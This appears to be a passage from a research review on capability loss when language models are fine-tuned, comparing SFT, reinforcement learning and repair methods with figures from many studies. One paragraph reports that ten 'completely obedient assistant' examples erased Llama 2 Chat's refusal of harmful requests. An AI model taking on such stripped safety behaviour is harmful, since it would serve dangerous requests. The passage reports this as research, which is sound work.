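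Fine-tuning on even a small dataset can coincide with a large loss of general ability. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) used about 1,700 examples to teach two small assistants, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-4B, to plan tasks with a fixed set of industrial software tools. The original Gemma model scored 0.47 out of 1 for choosing the right tools when its prompt described all of them. The best fine-tuned version scored 0.65 without the descriptions. But on 100 general multiple-choice questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and Qwen3-4B's from 75% to 46%.

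The test is large enough to show that Gemma lost some knowledge, because after training it missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and gained only 4, but it is too small to support finer comparisons. The Gemma version with fewer trained parameters got only two more questions right, which is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that training fewer parameters preserves more knowledge. Storing the original model's weights at lower precision changed its score by three. Qwen's logic score fell from 75% to 25%, but that category apparently had only eight questions. A larger share of Qwen's parameters was trained, but the two models differ in too many other ways to identify that as the cause.

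Similarity between the training and the lost ability could explain some of the results. In Oh and Gobet's experiment, performance fell in mathematics and planning but stayed stable on language tasks, as Majumdar's account of similar and dissimilar tasks would predict, although nobody measured how similar the tasks were. Part of the loss could also be a change in how the models answer, because GSM8K requires several lines of written working and the training rewarded only the participants' responses.

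Formatting probably explains one extreme result. Oh and Gobet tested Socrates, a model that other researchers had trained to predict how groups of people answer surveys. Its 14-billion-parameter version had an average loss of 8.65 on Psych-101, whereas guessing between two valid answers gives a loss of 0.69. The model must have put most of its probability on text that wasn't a valid response.

To test whether the subject itself matters, Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3 and kept the models and training settings the same. The general data didn't consistently cause less forgetting. It damaged mathematics and reasoning slightly more, but made the models less sensitive to rephrased questions. The legal subject matter therefore can't be the main cause of the forgetting. Perhaps training a finished assistant on any 60,000 examples undoes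 some of the much larger and more carefully balanced training its developer gave it.

The evidence on mixing in general data also seems to conflict. Kumar's mixture closed the gap on the general test, but Thede and colleagues found that removing the general half of their legal data helped some abilities and harmed others. Both experiments changed the mixture deliberately, although Kumar's mixed set was also much larger than the policy set. Most likely, general data mainly protects the abilities it exercises. Kumar's general questions closely matched the test, while a broad set of instructions may contain little that maintains a model's multilingual skills.

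### Specialists compared with general models

A hospital or bank might accept some loss of breadth if the specialist were the best model for its work. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models, six of them specialised for medicine, on 30 medical benchmarks. The specialised models did better than the general models they came from on nearly every benchmark, but large general models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, scored highest.

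The best specialist, Baichuan M3, has 235 billion parameters, the same number as the general model Qwen3 Thinking. On tasks with checkable answers, Baichuan was just behind, with an average win rate against other models of 59.8% to Qwen3's 60.3%. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan led 56.8% to 51.6%.

Earlier comparisons may have been unfair to specialists because of how answers were graded. Some of the coding specialists had given correct answers in an unexpected form, and Warner and colleagues found that medically trained models were more likely than others to do the same. They therefore wrote a grading program that accepted such answers.

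A newer general model can outperform a specialist built on an older one. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical training, had the highest average score.

Finance provides a sharper example. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, asked models to find errors inserted into Chinese financial documents, such as a growth figure that contradicts a table. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms:

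| Model | Type | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General; starting point for both specialists | 9.9 |
| Fin-R1 | Finance specialist | 3.2 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B | Finance specialist | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | Newer general model | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Newer general model | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | General | 48.3 |
| People | – | 63.6 |

One specialist scored higher than the model it was trained from, and the other scored only a third as high as its own starting model. The newer Qwen model beat both, even without reasoning. GPT-4o's lead is somewhat suspect because He and colleagues also used it to write the errors. Their Fin-R1 result shows that training on financial questions may not help with a different financial task. When they trained Qwen3-14B on error detection itself, its score improved by 10.7%.

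Specialised medical models seem to have their clearest advantage over general ones when they must rely on memory. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote conclusions for reviews of medical research. Judges rated the specialised MedGemma above the general Gemma when both worked from memory, but there was no significant difference when the models could consult source documents. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) also supplied the full text of a scientific article, and only one specialised model differed significantly from its general counterpart. A hospital with a good document search system may therefore gain little from a specialised model.

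*PsychiatryBench* (2025) reports a similar division between recall and broader reasoning. MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 80.4%, and did particularly well on factual multiple-choice questions. It scored 81.7% on plans for managing a patient's care, while the best general models scored about 96%.

Medical training doesn't always improve a model's understanding of medical terms. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. An analysis of the network's components suggested that the training had put too much weight on parts sensitive to jargon, without reorganising the underlying knowledge. If so, the model still had the knowledge but used it poorly.

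The case for specialising a model is stronger when a small model has to do the work of a large one. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on German medical text. Specialisation raised the win rate of their Qwen-based models against a general 24-billion-parameter model about 3.5-fold. The specialised models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages, and the researchers had to average the models' weights with another model's to restore their ability to follow instructions.

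A few developers report specialised models that improved in their field without an obvious loss elsewhere. The 32-billion-parameter finance model in *FEVO* (2025) beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on most of the paper's financial tests. In *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025), another finance model of that size scored 93.8% on MATH-500 and 68.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, matching or exceeding general reasoning models of similar size. Mathematics and scientific reasoning are close to the skills practised in this kind of training, so these scores don't show how it affected the models' fiction, conversation or other languages.

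## How the training method changes what is forgotten

In 2022, OpenAI found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including SQuAD (finding answers in a passage), DROP (counting or doing arithmetic with information in a passage), and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description). Translation from French to English also got worse.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by also training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Scores rose on all of these tests, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before.

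### SFT and reinforcement learning at equal gains

A fair comparison of training methods has to hold the gain on the new task constant, because a model that has barely learned that task has had little chance to forget old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model. They trained copies on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct answers written by larger models. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success on the task and had no KL penalty.

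The study trained dozens of models with different settings, measured each one's accuracy on the new task and on six older tests, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the new skill improved, the old scores stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in the old scores. In chemistry and tool use, early gains from SFT came with smaller losses, but these grew quickly as the model approached high accuracy on the new task.

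### Why a model's own samples keep it close

SFT pulls a model towards answers that somebody else wrote. If a model usually solves equations by substitution and every example uses elimination, training makes substitution less likely, although it was giving correct answers. Reinforcement learning works differently:

1. The model writes several answers, which are nearly always ones it already gives a reasonable probability.
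2. A checker marks each answer right or wrong.
3. Training makes the right answers more probable relative to the wrong ones.
4. The model, now slightly changed, writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the closest possible distribution that is always correct. Let p be the model's distribution over answers and q any distribution that contains only correct ones. Then

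KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p restricted to correct answers) − ln(p's probability of being correct)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the distance is smallest when q is the model's own distribution over correct answers. (The formula for reward training gives the same target when the reward is simply right or wrong and the KL penalty is very weak.)

In the researchers' toy task, a small network classifies images of handwritten digits, and an answer counts as correct if it is even for an even digit or odd for an odd one. Suppose that for an image of a 6, the network gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. Keeping only correct answers raises each even digit to 20%, a KL divergence of 0.22 from the starting point. If the SFT examples label every even image "0", training pushes that answer towards 100% and the divergence towards 1.83, although both versions would be perfectly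 accurate.

Under idealised assumptions, repeating the four steps leads to the closest accurate model that the network can represent. Neural networks don't generally satisfy those assumptions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) examined an apparent conflict between this result and the textbook contrast between the methods. In that contrast, reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which penalises a model only a little for dropping part of the target. The paper used simulated bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one, and reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. When the model had two bell curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other almost untouched, while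 forward KL took probability away from the old peak. A large language model is probably more like the two-peaked case. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task lay far from both starting peaks.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose, as an empirical law, that the KL divergence from the base model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks. If the law is reliable, a developer could watch for forgetting during training without testing every old skill.

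They developed it with the digit network, which had learned to classify both digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained the network only on digits and measured what it forgot about clothing. With roughly 500 trained versions per method, a single curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both SFT and reinforcement learning (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the same kind of curve accounted for 71%. The researchers attribute the remainder to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

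Other measures predicted forgetting much less well in the toy task. The size of the change in the network's weights had an R² between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on how it was measured, and changes in its internal activity had an R² between 0.52 and 0.55. Harmon and colleagues likewise found that the distance between the weights was a poor guide to forgetting in released models.

If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, SFT should cause little forgetting when its examples keep the model close. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution over correct labels for each digit image that was closest to the network's original probabilities, then ran SFT on labels drawn from it. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of examples causes the forgetting, rather than the SFT loss itself. However, they ran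 the test only on the toy task, which has ten possible answers, whereas nobody can list every correct answer to a request for an essay.

A practical substitute is to run SFT on answers that another copy of the model produced during reinforcement learning. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the language models gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than with reinforcement learning.

### Wrong answers and skipped updates

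Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it can learn from wrong answers, by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this explains its advantage by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
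| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce only raises the probability of the model's own correct answers, and SimPO is a preference method related to DPO. Forgetting depended on where the answers came from and hardly at all on whether training used wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the idea about wrong answers to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The June 2026 version of that paper gives a different explanation: GRPO does not change the model when all its answers to a question earn the same reward. SFT still pushes the model towards the reference answer then, even if the model has mastered the question or cannot solve it.

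The two explanations overlap. If a model answers a question correctly every time and training raises the probability of each answer it samples, those changes cancel out on average, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. Sampling from the model therefore produces much of this selectivity by itself. Lai and colleagues say their explanation is motivated by experiments and not formally proven.

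The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model that also processes images on seven sets of questions about pictures, one after another. With SFT, the final score on each set was on average 10.4 points below its best, compared with 2.3 points for GRPO. MMLU-Pro fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT and rose to 48.3% after GRPO. But the two methods didn't make equal gains on the new tasks. On a set of medical images, SFT reached 62% and GRPO 41%. The learning rate for SFT was also ten times as high.

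### Larger models

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with assistants of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number made from a given list of numbers, then tested it on the other tasks, harder mathematics and safety. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points:

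| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

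Some of the drops after SFT are too large to be ordinary loss of knowledge. After training on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero. The model had probably started answering every prompt as if it were a number puzzle.

The KL law predicted forgetting less well here. Across the 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Pooling the tasks may understate the relationship, since divergences on Countdown were often in the hundreds and those on the other tasks were all below 62. But the law also failed within a single task. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned MMLU from the larger model's answers, its divergence was 48 and it lost 28.9 points. When it learned from its own initial answers, its divergence was only 39,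 but it lost 34.6 points.

The simple version of the theory does not easily explain that last result. A model's own correct answers are samples from the closest distribution that is always correct, so SFT on them should do little damage. The model had up to five of these answers per question and trained on them twice, so it may have learned those particular answers too closely instead of the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers before each pass through the data, the models forgot little or nothing and became at least about as accurate on the new task as with ordinary SFT.

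Size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with higher scores on the old tests but faced the same trade-off.

The results from legal training are more mixed. When Thede and colleagues ran SFT and DPO under matched conditions, SFT lowered scores by 12.7% on average and DPO by 2.7%. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so sampling from the model can't be the only way to limit forgetting. DPO also compares the model with its starting version throughout training, which SimPO does not, and this may be why DPO caused so little forgetting. GRPO lowered scores by about 4%, with larger losses for the Llama model in following instructions and keeping to formats. Reinforcement learning can therefore cause forgetting too, particularly when the reward comes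 from a learned model, as it did here, instead of a known answer.

### The learning rate

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (November 2026) challenge the claim that SFT causes forgetting because it uses outside answers. They argue that earlier comparisons used overly aggressive SFT settings. The two settings that matter most are the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each step.

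Joshi and colleagues repeated a tool-use experiment from a later study by Shenfeld and other co-authors, which used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more accuracy on the old ones. They also reran the worst SFT case in the table above, in which Llama lost 38.5 points after training on MMLU. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and the old scores hardly fell.

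This considerably weakens the case for reinforcement learning but doesn't settle the matter, because Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate on models trained on their own initial answers, and those models forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the settings. A gentler setting probably keeps a model closer to its starting point, in which case the new result would be consistent with the KL law and would show only that sampling from the model is one of several ways to stay close.

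Joshi and colleagues then compared well-tuned SFT with self-distillation, a method that trains on the model's own outputs. One copy of the model has a worked example in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The other copy has only the question, writes its own answer, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The researchers chose settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the change on the old ones:

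| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive with self-distillation in chemistry and tool use but clearly worse on the bar exam. With losses capped at 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before losses became severe. The main conclusions were the same for a 14-billion-parameter model.

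Most of the loss was on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematics or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, stayed fairly stable. This suggests the models kept much of their knowledge but became worse at producing the required kind of answer.

Careful tuning takes computing power, because a developer has to train several versions and test old skills as well as the new one. The full search covered 21 combinations of settings for SFT. A shorter search tried only four and found the best combination for chemistry and tool use, but a slightly worse one for the bar exam. Three tests of old skills were enough to choose the same settings as the full set of nine categories.

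### What other remedies cost

Replay means mixing old training data into the new, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Lai and colleagues tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned three sets of picture questions in turn. With 25% replayed examples, forgetting under SFT fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points, but accuracy on the newest set also fell, from 67.6% to 64.5%. Forgetting under GRPO was 0.4 points without replay. Replay also requires the old data, and companies that adapt someone else's model rarely have its pretraining text.

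KL penalties have reduced forgetting less than one would expect if divergence predicts forgetting. When Ouyang and colleagues strengthened the penalty in InstructGPT's training, the reward fell significantly and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Mixing in pretraining text restored more of those scores and reduced the reward less. Chen and colleagues got much the same trade-off from GRPO with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that the penalty had only a small effect on image tasks.

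One reason may be that reinforcement learning on the model's own answers already keeps it close to the original model, so the penalty has little effect. Another is that developers usually calculate the penalty on prompts for the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this can protect old tasks only if their data resemble the new data. The penalty may still help keep training stable. Without it, Lai and colleagues' training became unstable late in the sequence, and they had to restart it several times.

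Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits what training can change. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two much smaller matrices. Their inner dimension, the rank, sets how complex the correction can be. In Thede and colleagues' tests on legal SFT, models trained at higher ranks learned more law but lost more of their general abilities.

After training, a developer can use weight averaging, which moves each weight of the original model part of the way towards its value in the trained model and requires no further training. In the same legal tests, moving the weights further towards their trained values improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Thede and colleagues conclude that both LoRA and averaging reduce forgetting only by giving up some of the gain.

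Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, measured this trade-off for a narrower skill, keeping track of instructions that change during a conversation. For example, a user may ask for bullet points and later withdraw the request, but many models go on using them. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and then DPO, and averaged the result with the original model. In the table, "relapse" is how often the model still obeyed withdrawn instructions, and "success" is the share of conversations without any mistake. All figures are percentages:

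| Share of the change kept | Relapse | Success | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 13.0 | 29.0 | 72.5 | 40.0 |
| 50% | 15.2 | 41.3 | 70.6 | 40.7 |
| 75% | 12.5 | 39.7 | 68.6 | 37.4 |
| 100% (fully trained) | 9.4 | 37.0 | 66.0 | 33.6 |

IFEval and Multi-IF test instructions that users never withdraw. Halving the change recovered most of the loss on IFEval and all of the loss on Multi-IF, but it also erased the improvement in relapse. Before training, Varshney and Yadav had set a target of clearly lower relapse with an IFEval score within 2 points of the original, and neither average met it.

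How much a developer loses by averaging depends on which gain they care about. The half-way model had the highest success rate because it was better at following the instructions still in force. Each success rate is uncertain by about 5 points, so the half-way model's lead over the fully trained model could be chance, but its lead over the original is too large to be chance.

SFT caused nearly all of the drop in IFEval, lowering the score from 72.5% to 66.7%. DPO lowered it by another 0.7 points but produced all of the improvement in relapse. The SFT stages also used LoRA and relied largely on answers the model wrote itself, but these precautions did not prevent the loss. Varshney and Yadav suggest mixing general instructions into the training data to keep both skills, but they did not test this.

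## Attempts to bring lost abilities back

Developers who can't prevent a loss can try to reverse it, and how easily the ability returns helps show whether it was hidden or erased. If a new prompt restores the ability, it must have been there all along, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Training changes the weights and could teach the ability again, so recovery by training is evidence of a hidden ability only if it is much faster than learning from scratch.

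### What counts as a fair test

Much of the thinking about relearning speed comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen material, such as private data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) points out that whether information was hidden or removed can't be determined from the number of steps a model needs to relearn it alone. Some unlearning methods are designed to slow down later training, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the information was removed.

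For facts, a better test is to retrain the model on some of them and test it on the others. Suppose a model could once give the birthdays of 1,000 people and now gets them all wrong. Researchers train it on 500 and test it on the other 500. The model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, so correct answers must come from what it stored earlier.

This doesn't work for skills, because practice on some problems helps with others. A model that trains on 500 algebra exercises will do better on new ones even if it had forgotten all its algebra. Testing a skill therefore requires the comparison described earlier, with a network that never had the skill. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proposes a similar standard for unlearning, comparing the model with one retrained without the material.

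Some improvement may have little to do with the lost ability. In *BLUR* (2025), models recovered some supposedly forgotten answers after training on barely related text, and even meaningless filler text helped slightly. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with sentence structure similar to that of the forgotten material restored much more of it than text on the same topic did.

### Recovery by prompting

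In an early demonstration from 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan recovered some abilities that had seemed lost after fine-tuning by translating prompts into other languages. They argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a fine-tuned model often keeps its old abilities but treats too many prompts as examples of the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning data is mostly in English, so translation made the prompts look less like it.

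After twenty large training updates on everyday instructions, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) stopped reasoning before it answered, and it solved at most about a third of a set of competition mathematics problems. When Sheikh started each response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, it solved 94.7%, the same as before the updates, so the updates had only changed whether the model reasoned by default.

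### Recovery from a few old examples

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, first examined how a model loses and recovers its safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat initially scored 100% on a standard test of resistance to harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it the identity of a completely obedient assistant lowered the score to 0%. The researchers then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score returned to about 99%.

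This recovery was quick, but the experiment has no control. Refusing is a simple pattern, and ten examples might also teach it to a model that never had safety training.

Their experiment with invented facts is more convincing. They trained a new network on biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, with details such as birthday, university and employer, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

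To see what remained, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the network from different points in training on half of the original questions. They tested each copy on the other half, so the retraining couldn't supply the test answers. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training recovered to 96%. The network had therefore kept almost all the facts but lost the ability to use them in answers, though the missing 4% may have been erased.

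Something similar can happen in real assistants. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in turn, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero, then rose again during training on a later one. In the biography experiment, keeping the network's lowest layers fixed prevented much of the loss, raising final accuracy from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried that didn't use stored old data reached at most 22%.

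### Mathematics restored by other kinds of chat

Recipes such as LIMO teach reasoning by training a model on a small set of worked solutions many times over. Sheikh tested how well the reasoning survives when someone later trains the model for an unrelated purpose. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, could already solve 94.7% of the test problems. Sheikh trained three copies on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, then gave each copy further training that taught no mathematics. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with the reasoning marker supplied each time:

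| Solutions in the first round | After the first round | After one pass of everyday instructions | After 20 large updates on instructions | After 20 large updates on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Same problems as the 579, new solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

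Only the copy that had seen the same solutions repeatedly got worse. Sheikh first tried prompting it, adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the large instruction updates but only 6.5% after the bare-answer training. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, the result meant the model had lost the competence itself.

Further training showed that this conclusion was wrong. After the large instruction updates, a single update on new mathematics solutions raised the score from 59.3% to 84.7%. Five updates, using 160 examples in all, closed 98% of the gap to the copy that had seen each solution once. The same training barely changed that copy's score, but it had little room to improve.

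The mathematics examples could have taught some mathematics, so Sheikh also tried chat prompts from non-mathematical sources, with responses in which the base model reasoned before answering. Twenty updates on these closed 98% of the gap after the instruction training and 97% after the bare-answer training. The new examples contained almost no mathematics, so the model must have kept its mathematical skill and lost a reliable way of using it.

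The loss still matters to anyone who fine-tunes such a model and does no further training. Mixing a small share of the original solutions into a gentler version of the later training prevented the loss.

Sheikh used LoRA throughout, so the base model's weights never changed, and training all the weights might do more lasting damage. The results also concern a skill the base model already had. Sheikh separately trained models to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a token limit, which the base model almost never managed. Twenty large instruction updates wiped out this new skill in all three copies, including those trained on no solution more than once.

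### Learning to take the other side again

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether models they trained to favor one side of a cultural disagreement could still take the other. Their 2,953 questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, including attitudes to authority, uncertainty and competition. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side.

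They measured a model's default by how often it chose the trained side when the prompt favored neither. To measure steerability, they told it to answer from one side and then from the other, and counted a question only if it followed both instructions. To measure recognition, they described each side in turn and asked which answer matched it, again counting only questions where the model was right both times. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with SFT, averaged over 12 copies, as percentages of questions left out of training:

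| Measure | Original model | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer on the trained side | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Steerability towards both sides | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognition of both sides | 76 | 11 | 94 |

Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side by default on nearly all questions. Llama's steerability fell more slowly. It was still 27% after 48 updates and approached zero only with much more training.

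A model that chose at random would follow both instructions on a quarter of the questions. Llama did so on 0.9%, which means it almost always gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. Its recognition score was also below chance, so it may have been repeating a habitual answer there too. If so, the score could understate how well it still understood the two views.

Llama kept more of the ability when it answered in its own words. A language model rated its answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the requested view. When Llama was asked to argue against its training, its average score fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 at the end. Its answers still leaned towards the requested side, even though it almost never chose that side in the multiple-choice test.

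The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at four strengths. The model's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every strength, but steerability stayed above 80% with the gentlest training and fell below 25% with the strongest. With gentle training, developers may therefore be able to choose a model's default answer and still steer it to the alternatives.

To restore steerability, Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models only on recognition questions. A few updates raised steerability above 90%, including on questions about work and family, topics absent from all the training. By default, ten of the 12 copies still chose the originally trained side at least 92% of the time, but one copy's rate fell to 35%. Steerability also returned when the models answered in their own words, although about 13% of these written answers were now unusable.

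This training may have done more than recover an old ability. The researchers acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on recognition may directly teach the models to be steered. The models also became more steerable than the original, with a larger improvement on political survey questions, where the two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. On those questions, steerability was 46% in the original model, 31% after one-sided training and 66% after recognition training.

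At least some of that improvement must be new learning. A fair control would be to give the original model the same recognition training and measure how much it improves. If the original model also rose quickly to about 95% on the cultural questions, fast recovery in the one-sided models would be weaker evidence of what they had kept.

### Repairing a specialist

In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to restore a specialized model's general abilities without giving up its new skill. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 12 narrow tasks, such as classifying contract clauses. They then gave each fine-tuned model a small network that corrects the model's internal activity just before it predicts a token. A gate uses the prompt to set the strength of the correction, which should be close to full for general questions and close to zero for the narrow task.

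Training a separate repair for every specialist would be slow, so another network generates the repair's weights from the differences between the specialist's internal activity and the base model's on 150 general prompts. The researchers trained this network on nine specialists at a time and tested it on the remaining three.

In the main test, the repaired models reached 93.4% of their base models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the specialists' average score on their own tasks. But the specialists already had about 82.5% of the base models' general score before the repair, according to the published results, so the repair closed about three fifths of the gap. Some abilities recovered much better than others, as these averages for the three test specialists show:

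| Test | Qwen base | Specialised | Repaired | Llama base | Specialised | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given answers (12 tests) | 65.8 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 62.7 | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 39.3 | 12.3 | 38.4 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 25.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 8.5 | 19.3 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 63.8 | 29.2 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 8.9 | 22.9 |

Qwen's mathematics came back almost completely, but in coding both models regained only between a third and a half of what they had lost.

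The repair also taught the models, because Tang and colleagues trained it on general questions with correct answers. Some scores rose well above the base model's, in one case from 51.4% to 70.4%. A single repair shared by all the Qwen specialists gave about two thirds of the improvement, so most of the benefit didn't depend on what each one had lost. Removing the LoRA weights would be enough to bring back the base model. HyperRepair is therefore useful mainly for combining two sets of skills, and it provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning hides abilities or erases them.

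### Imitating an author

The complaint that assistants have become poor imitators of books can be tested with readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs to imitate 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author being imitated, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the passage.

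For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. The training data left out the original passages that the test was based on.

Readers then compared a human passage with a model's passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one or, with the author's own passage beside them, the one closer to the author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. The table gives the odds ratios, where a value above 1 favors the model:

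| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

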